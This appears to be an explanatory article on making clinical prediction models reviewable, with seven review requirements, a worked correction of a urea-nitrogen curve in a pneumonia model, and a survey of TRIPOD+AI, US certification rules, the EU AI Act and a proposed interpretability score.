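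The additive version is also less transparent than a GAM trained on tabular data. A doctor can see how much the medical history added to the risk, but not how the language model arrived at that score. Even so, K and colleagues found a fault by looking at the scores in a version that split the notes into 50 questions and answers. The model gave different risks to patients described as breathing "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing.

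## What clinical models should be required to show

A hospital that asks its supplier for a transparent model may still receive one that nobody can check. With current default settings, an EBM for the pneumonia data would have 46 curves and 138 heat maps, and its standard graphs would leave out the score for missing values. The hospital therefore has to specify what the model must show, and each requirement should prevent a failure that has happened or could easily happen.

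### Seven requirements and the failures they prevent

1. The developer should open every learned pattern to inspection, including the weak ones. A list of the most important features would probably have left out asthma. If 5% of patients have asthma and it lowers their log-odds of death by 0.22, the centred term moves a patient's log-odds by only about 0.02 on average. The age curve, which runs from −0.27 to +0.35, would rank far above it.

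2. The graphs should show jumps and missing values exactly as the model uses them. "Not measured" needs its own bar, and the caption should explain how the developer filled any gaps. Otherwise a patient with poor lungs and a measured PF ratio of 323 can get the low risk of people whose lungs worried nobody.

3. Each curve needs error bars and, underneath, a histogram of the patients behind it. A histogram would have exposed the empty stretch between heart rates of 40 and 120 at a glance. Error bars might not have, because a tree-based model can extend the same neighbouring value across the gap in every resample.

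4. The model should have few enough terms for people to review. The team that inspected the intensive-care readmission model spent about three minutes on each of its 85 terms. At that pace, the 184 graphs of the default pneumonia EBM would take about nine hours. The 30-day readmission model, with 4,456 terms, would take 223 hours, or 28 working days.

5. Every edit should leave a record of the old version, the new version and the reason. Without one, a modeller who retrains the model on new data will bring back the asthma term that a doctor deleted last year, and nobody may notice. *Medical Heuristic Learning* describes a system for clinical rules that keeps every valid version it produces during training. It points out that the curves of an additive model, although people can inspect them, do not necessarily come with such a history.

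6. The developer should state what treatment the predictions assume. For the invented hospital, the statement would be that the 5% risk for asthmatics applies only if all of them go to intensive care. If a shortage of beds cut that share, staff would then know that the old figure no longer held.

7. Clinicians should review the model before the hospital uses it and again after each update. Two teams should work separately, since the twelve doctors who judged the same eight graphs hardly agreed on which to keep. After an update, they can concentrate on new terms and on curves that have moved, as long as someone also checks whether care or measurement has changed. A new procedure for a clotting test can make an old curve unsafe although the curve itself is the same as before.

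A black-box model can meet the last three requirements but not the first. Its developer can plot approximate patterns, which may be useful, but a reviewer can't be sure that they include the one that matters.

### Where the requirements conflict

Doctors find smooth curves easier to read than jagged ones, but smoothing can hide a treatment threshold. If the death rate drops from 24% to 16% at the threshold, a smoothed curve might show about 20% on both sides. That forecast is too low just before the drop and too high just after it. It also underestimates the risk without treatment, which is about 24% on both sides.

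The graph should show the curve the model uses. A smoothed line drawn on top can help readers see the overall trend. If the reviewers smooth the model itself, they are editing it and should record the change.

Shortening a model to make it easier to review can hide some of its patterns. Dropping all 500 heat maps from the 30-day readmission model would save 25 hours of review and lower its AUC by only 0.004, but it would leave 3,956 curves, so the developer would have to drop features as well. The remaining features can take on the pattern of a dropped one, as inhaler use can for asthma, and the shorter model is then harder to check than the longer one.

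A sensible compromise is for developers to name in advance the conditions that change how doctors treat patients, such as asthma, pregnancy and chronic dialysis, and to keep the columns that record them even if they add little to accuracy. Developers can then prune the other columns and check whether the average prediction for each named group has shifted.

A histogram of patients' ages could identify the only patient aged 104, so the developer may have to combine the bars with the fewest patients before showing the graph outside the hospital.

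### Reviewing one curve in an admission model

An imaginary hospital wants to use an explainable boosting machine (EBM) to decide which pneumonia patients can go home. It has trained the model on past inpatients to predict death within 30 days, and plans to discharge patients with a predicted risk below 4%.

The reviewers notice a drop in the curve for urea nitrogen. Risk rises steadily up to a reading of 19 mg/dL, where the curve adds 0.30 to the log-odds. At 20 the contribution falls to −0.05, and then it starts to rise again. For two patients whose other results give a risk of 4%, the model predicts 5.3% for the one with a reading of 19 and 3.8% for the one with a reading of 20, so the patient with slightly worse kidneys would go home.

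They first check whether the drop is an error. The histogram shows about a thousand patients on each side of it, and the error bars are much narrower than the drop. Missing values have their own code, so filled-in averages are not the cause. The developer also generates artificial outcomes from a smooth curve and retrains the model on them. No drop appears at 20, which suggests that the algorithm did not produce the original one.

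The treatment records offer a better explanation. A common score for the severity of pneumonia counts a urea nitrogen of about 20 as a warning sign, and this hospital uses the same cut-off to assign monitored beds. It monitored 20% of the patients at 19 and 65% of those at 20. If nothing else changes at the cut-off, the reviewers can estimate the risk without monitoring, r, and the reduction that monitoring brings, d, for patients like this one:

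r − 0.20d = 5.3%

r − 0.65d = 3.8%

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d = 3.3 percentage points, and so r = 6.0%.

Keeping the curve would be right if the hospital only wanted to forecast deaths under its present rules. Rejecting it would lose information, because the model would then add no risk for failing kidneys to a patient with a reading of 60. The reviewers edit the curve instead, raising it by 0.48 from 20 upwards. This brings the patient's predicted risk at 20 to 6.0%, and the patient stays in hospital. They leave the part below 20 alone, although it is slightly too low for the same reason. They also compare average predictions on either side of the cut-off, in case the creatinine curve contains a similar drop.

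The curve still needs investigation. Everyone in the records was an inpatient, so 6.0% is the risk on an ordinary ward, and the risk at home could be higher. The estimate also comes from patients near the cut-off and may be wrong for those far above it. A patient at 20 whose other results give a risk of 2% now has a predicted risk of 3.0% and still goes home. The reviewers ask the hospital to call such patients after a week, and they set a date to re-examine the curve.

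The reviewers record both versions, the calculation, and the assumption about monitoring, and warn that retraining will bring the drop back. The model becomes slightly less accurate on past patients, as they expected, because those patients benefited from monitoring. If the reviewers had found a dozen such drops and no data to correct them, they should have rejected the model for this purpose.

### Reporting guidelines

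No major rule or guideline requires a review of the patterns a clinical model has learned. The main reporting standard is TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models, which is voluntary unless a journal requires it. Under one item, researchers should provide the full model in some form, such as a formula, code or an online interface, and state any limits on access. An additive model's full formula contains every curve, but researchers can meet the same item for a black box with an interface that returns predictions and reveals no patterns.

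In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) say that TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, a companion tool for judging the risk of bias, focus mainly on complete methods and bias rather than interpretability. They propose three additions. Researchers should check that explanations make clinical sense, both overall and for single patients. They should also repeat the explanations on, for example, 1,000 resampled datasets, and fail the model if influential features change rank sharply or reverse direction. A model should also fail if its main explanations depend on features with no plausible link to the disease.

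The asthma pattern could pass the last two tests. It is stable because it is a real pattern in the data, and asthma has an obvious link to pneumonia. Only the direction of the effect is wrong, so reviewers would have to check the direction of each effect as well as whether the feature belongs in the model.

The paper's own example, a model of *E. coli* infection in 52,554 intensive-care patients, shows another gap. Its developers filled missing values with MissForest, which Chen and colleagues found could spread the low risk of untested patients across a whole curve. Repeating the explanation a thousand times on the filled-in table would not reveal this problem. Zhang, Xu and Smith accept post hoc explanations if researchers test them in these ways, but want an interpretable model to remain a benchmark when it predicts about as well.

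### American rules

American device law comes closest to requiring reasons for a model's recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. One condition of this exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, data and validation, and a warning when a patient's data are incomplete. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation.

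A supplier could probably meet this condition with a general description of the method and a list of the patient's main risk factors, neither of which would have to include the asthma curve. Software that fails the condition can still be sold as a device after any review the FDA requires. A readable model may therefore be exempt from FDA review because clinicians can check it, even if none of them does.

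A second set of rules covers electronic health record software, which needs federal certification for hospitals to use it in certain Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to provide 31 "source attributes" about the tool since January 2025. People often call this information a model card. *Decision support interventions* (2024), the official guide to the rule, lists the attributes, which include the tool's purpose, its known risks, the patients in its training data, its performance and the schedule for updates.

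None of the 31 attributes is a pattern the model has learned. The developer must disclose whether the model uses certain features, such as race, sex and date of birth, but not how it uses them. A history of asthma is not one of the named features. A developer who had found the asthma problem would have to report it as a known risk, but one who had never looked would have nothing to report. For some attributes, including testing on outside data, the software can indicate that no information is available. The rule also requires developers to analyse risks to eight characteristics of a tool, including its "intelligibility", but it does not require them to show anyone the model's curves.

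Even these requirements are about to end. HTI-5, a new rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their hospital's leaders and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" Two years later, ONC justified the removal partly on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the model cards. Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) reports that ONC scaled back its original proposal considerably, but the final rule still removes the model cards.

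Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A hospital that does this could ask for the curves in the same clause.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that need an outside assessment under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does. The EU has postponed these requirements, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amending law in late June. The European Parliament's online guide *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, and those for the sensitive uses listed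 in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that describe their capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee them. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile, 2025) argues that real oversight would require some explainability, but finds that the Act doesn't specifically require it. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) also describes the Act as technology-neutral. A supplier might therefore comply either by showing the curves of an explainable boosting machine (EBM) or by attaching SHAP values to a black-box model.

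Technical standards could make these duties more concrete, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers how companies manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. Giorgetti and colleagues read it narrowly, as covering the AI's role in the decision but not how the system works or why it produced its output. The article also mentions the main elements of the decision, so a patient might learn a little more. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, which leaves out most medical AI but includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A model that helps an emergency department decide whom to admit might fall under Article 86, while a model that predicts readmission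 for ward patients probably would not.

The Medical Device Regulation already requires clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale, but its software requirements do not mention learned patterns.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Learned patterns | Reasons for one output | Documentation and performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | voluntary | only if the model supplied is readable | no | yes |
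| US exemption for decision support | in force; guidance revised in January 2026 | no | yes, the basis of a recommendation | yes, in the guidance |
| US certification of health records | source attributes end on 28 December 2026 | no | no | yes |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | from December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (products) | no | enough to interpret the output | yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | depends on the Annex III rules, from December 2027 | no | the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | no |
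| EU Medical Device Regulation | in force | no | no | yes |

### Should the law require readable models?

The most practical objection is the time and money required. If three people each spend four hours on a model, that takes only 12 hours of skilled time, but a hospital that retrains 50 models every year would need 600 hours annually, before investigating any suspicious curves. Suppliers would have costs too. The American government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but the model cards account for only part of that figure, which covers the whole rule, including the removal of 14 certification criteria and the revision of seven others. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that lower barriers will bring in more suppliers and give hospitals more choice. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) similarly argues that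 Europe's AI Act places excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly provided more time.

A legal requirement that clinical models be interpretable could lead to deaths if it excluded a more accurate black-box model, and a rule written for tabular data would make little sense for X-rays.

Publishing information also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. ONC makes this point about unopened model cards. Giorgetti and colleagues cite an experiment on prescribing in which AI advice strongly influenced doctors, but advice with an explanation influenced them no more than advice alone. Ghassemi and colleagues oppose making explanations a condition of clinical use for related reasons.

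These last objections concern doctors at the bedside, but a review of the curves doesn't depend on them. Most public comments on HTI-5 opposed removing the model cards, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. Giorgetti and colleagues conclude that explanations currently seem better suited to checking how a system works overall than to explaining single results.

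The main argument for requiring suppliers to disclose a model's curves is that hospitals can't inspect what a supplier keeps secret. A large hospital may be able to insist on disclosure in its contract, but a small one has little bargaining power. A legal duty would give both the same information, and if one hospital found a fault, its warning could protect patients at the others.

Regulators can also find faults without seeing inside a model. Medicare has been testing AI in six states to screen requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. They had reversed more than half of the AI's refusals, which was enough to show that something was wrong. They could do this because a clinician can look at a refused request and decide that it should have been approved. A hospital that sends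 an asthmatic home has no such review, and may learn of the mistake only if the patient dies.

Developers of tabular models that influence treatment or decide who gets care should either supply a readable model or train one on the same data for comparison and report how much less accurate it is. A hospital could then choose the black box if the difference was large, ideally with a trial to show that patients benefit. This rule would be better than a ban on black boxes and would burden developers much less, because training an additive model takes little time once the table exists. It would also produce comparisons that are now scarce, since studies of new black boxes often leave out additive models. The developer could also show the hospital the comparison model's curves. These would not describe the black box exactly, but if they showed asthma lowering a patient's predicted risk, that would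 be a good reason to test the black box on patients with asthma.

### A score for interpretability

Regulators and buyers might enforce a requirement more easily if they could measure how interpretable a model is. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) proposes a way to score tabular foundation models for hospitals. The system, OpTFM, has 25 sub-scores in six groups, one of which is interpretability. A hospital gives each sub-score a weight, and the model with the highest weighted total ranks first.

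Interpretability has four sub-scores, which cover how clearly the model identifies the features behind a prediction, how comprehensible its structure is, whether similar patients get similar explanations, and how accurate the explanations for single patients are. These are reasonable things to measure, but the paper does not measure them. It starts every sub-score at 10 and subtracts a point for each desirable property that the published literature does not document. All four interpretability sub-scores depend on the same property, "interpretable outputs or feature importance", so the only possible totals before weighting are 40 if it is documented and 36 if it is not.

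The paper's example of screening for iron deficiency shows the consequences:

| Model | Interpretability (out of 190) | Scalability (out of 110) | Total (out of 1,020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 171 | 110 | 966 |
| TabICL | 171 | 110 | 966 |
| SAINT | 190 | 81 | 948 |

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues rank interpretability as one of the two highest priorities for this task and scalability as the lowest. Yet SAINT gains only 19 points for interpretability and loses 29 for scalability. Several missing properties can lower a model's scalability score, but only one can lower its interpretability score, so the weights don't produce the priorities the hospital chose. A model with no documented means of explanation still gets 90% for interpretability.

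The system also can't distinguish a ranking of features from a complete set of curves. By its rules, GAMformer, whose predictions a person can reproduce by looking up values from its curves and adding them, would score the same as a network that only reports which features it relied on most. The first sub-score is meant to be higher when the important features are the ones experts expect, so even if it were measured properly, a model with a visible strange pattern could score lower than one where the pattern is hidden.

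The rankings also depend on how people read the literature. When the researchers rescored the models using independent comparisons instead of each model's own paper, three of the top eight dropped out. They acknowledge this and describe the scores as estimates that cannot replace direct measurement. The method does let a hospital trace every lost point to a stated property and dispute it.

A more useful score would measure what reviewers can do with the model. It could include the share of planted errors they find in a fixed number of hours and the number of sound patterns they wrongly remove. A network explained only by a list of important features would probably score badly, and so might an EBM with 138 heat maps.
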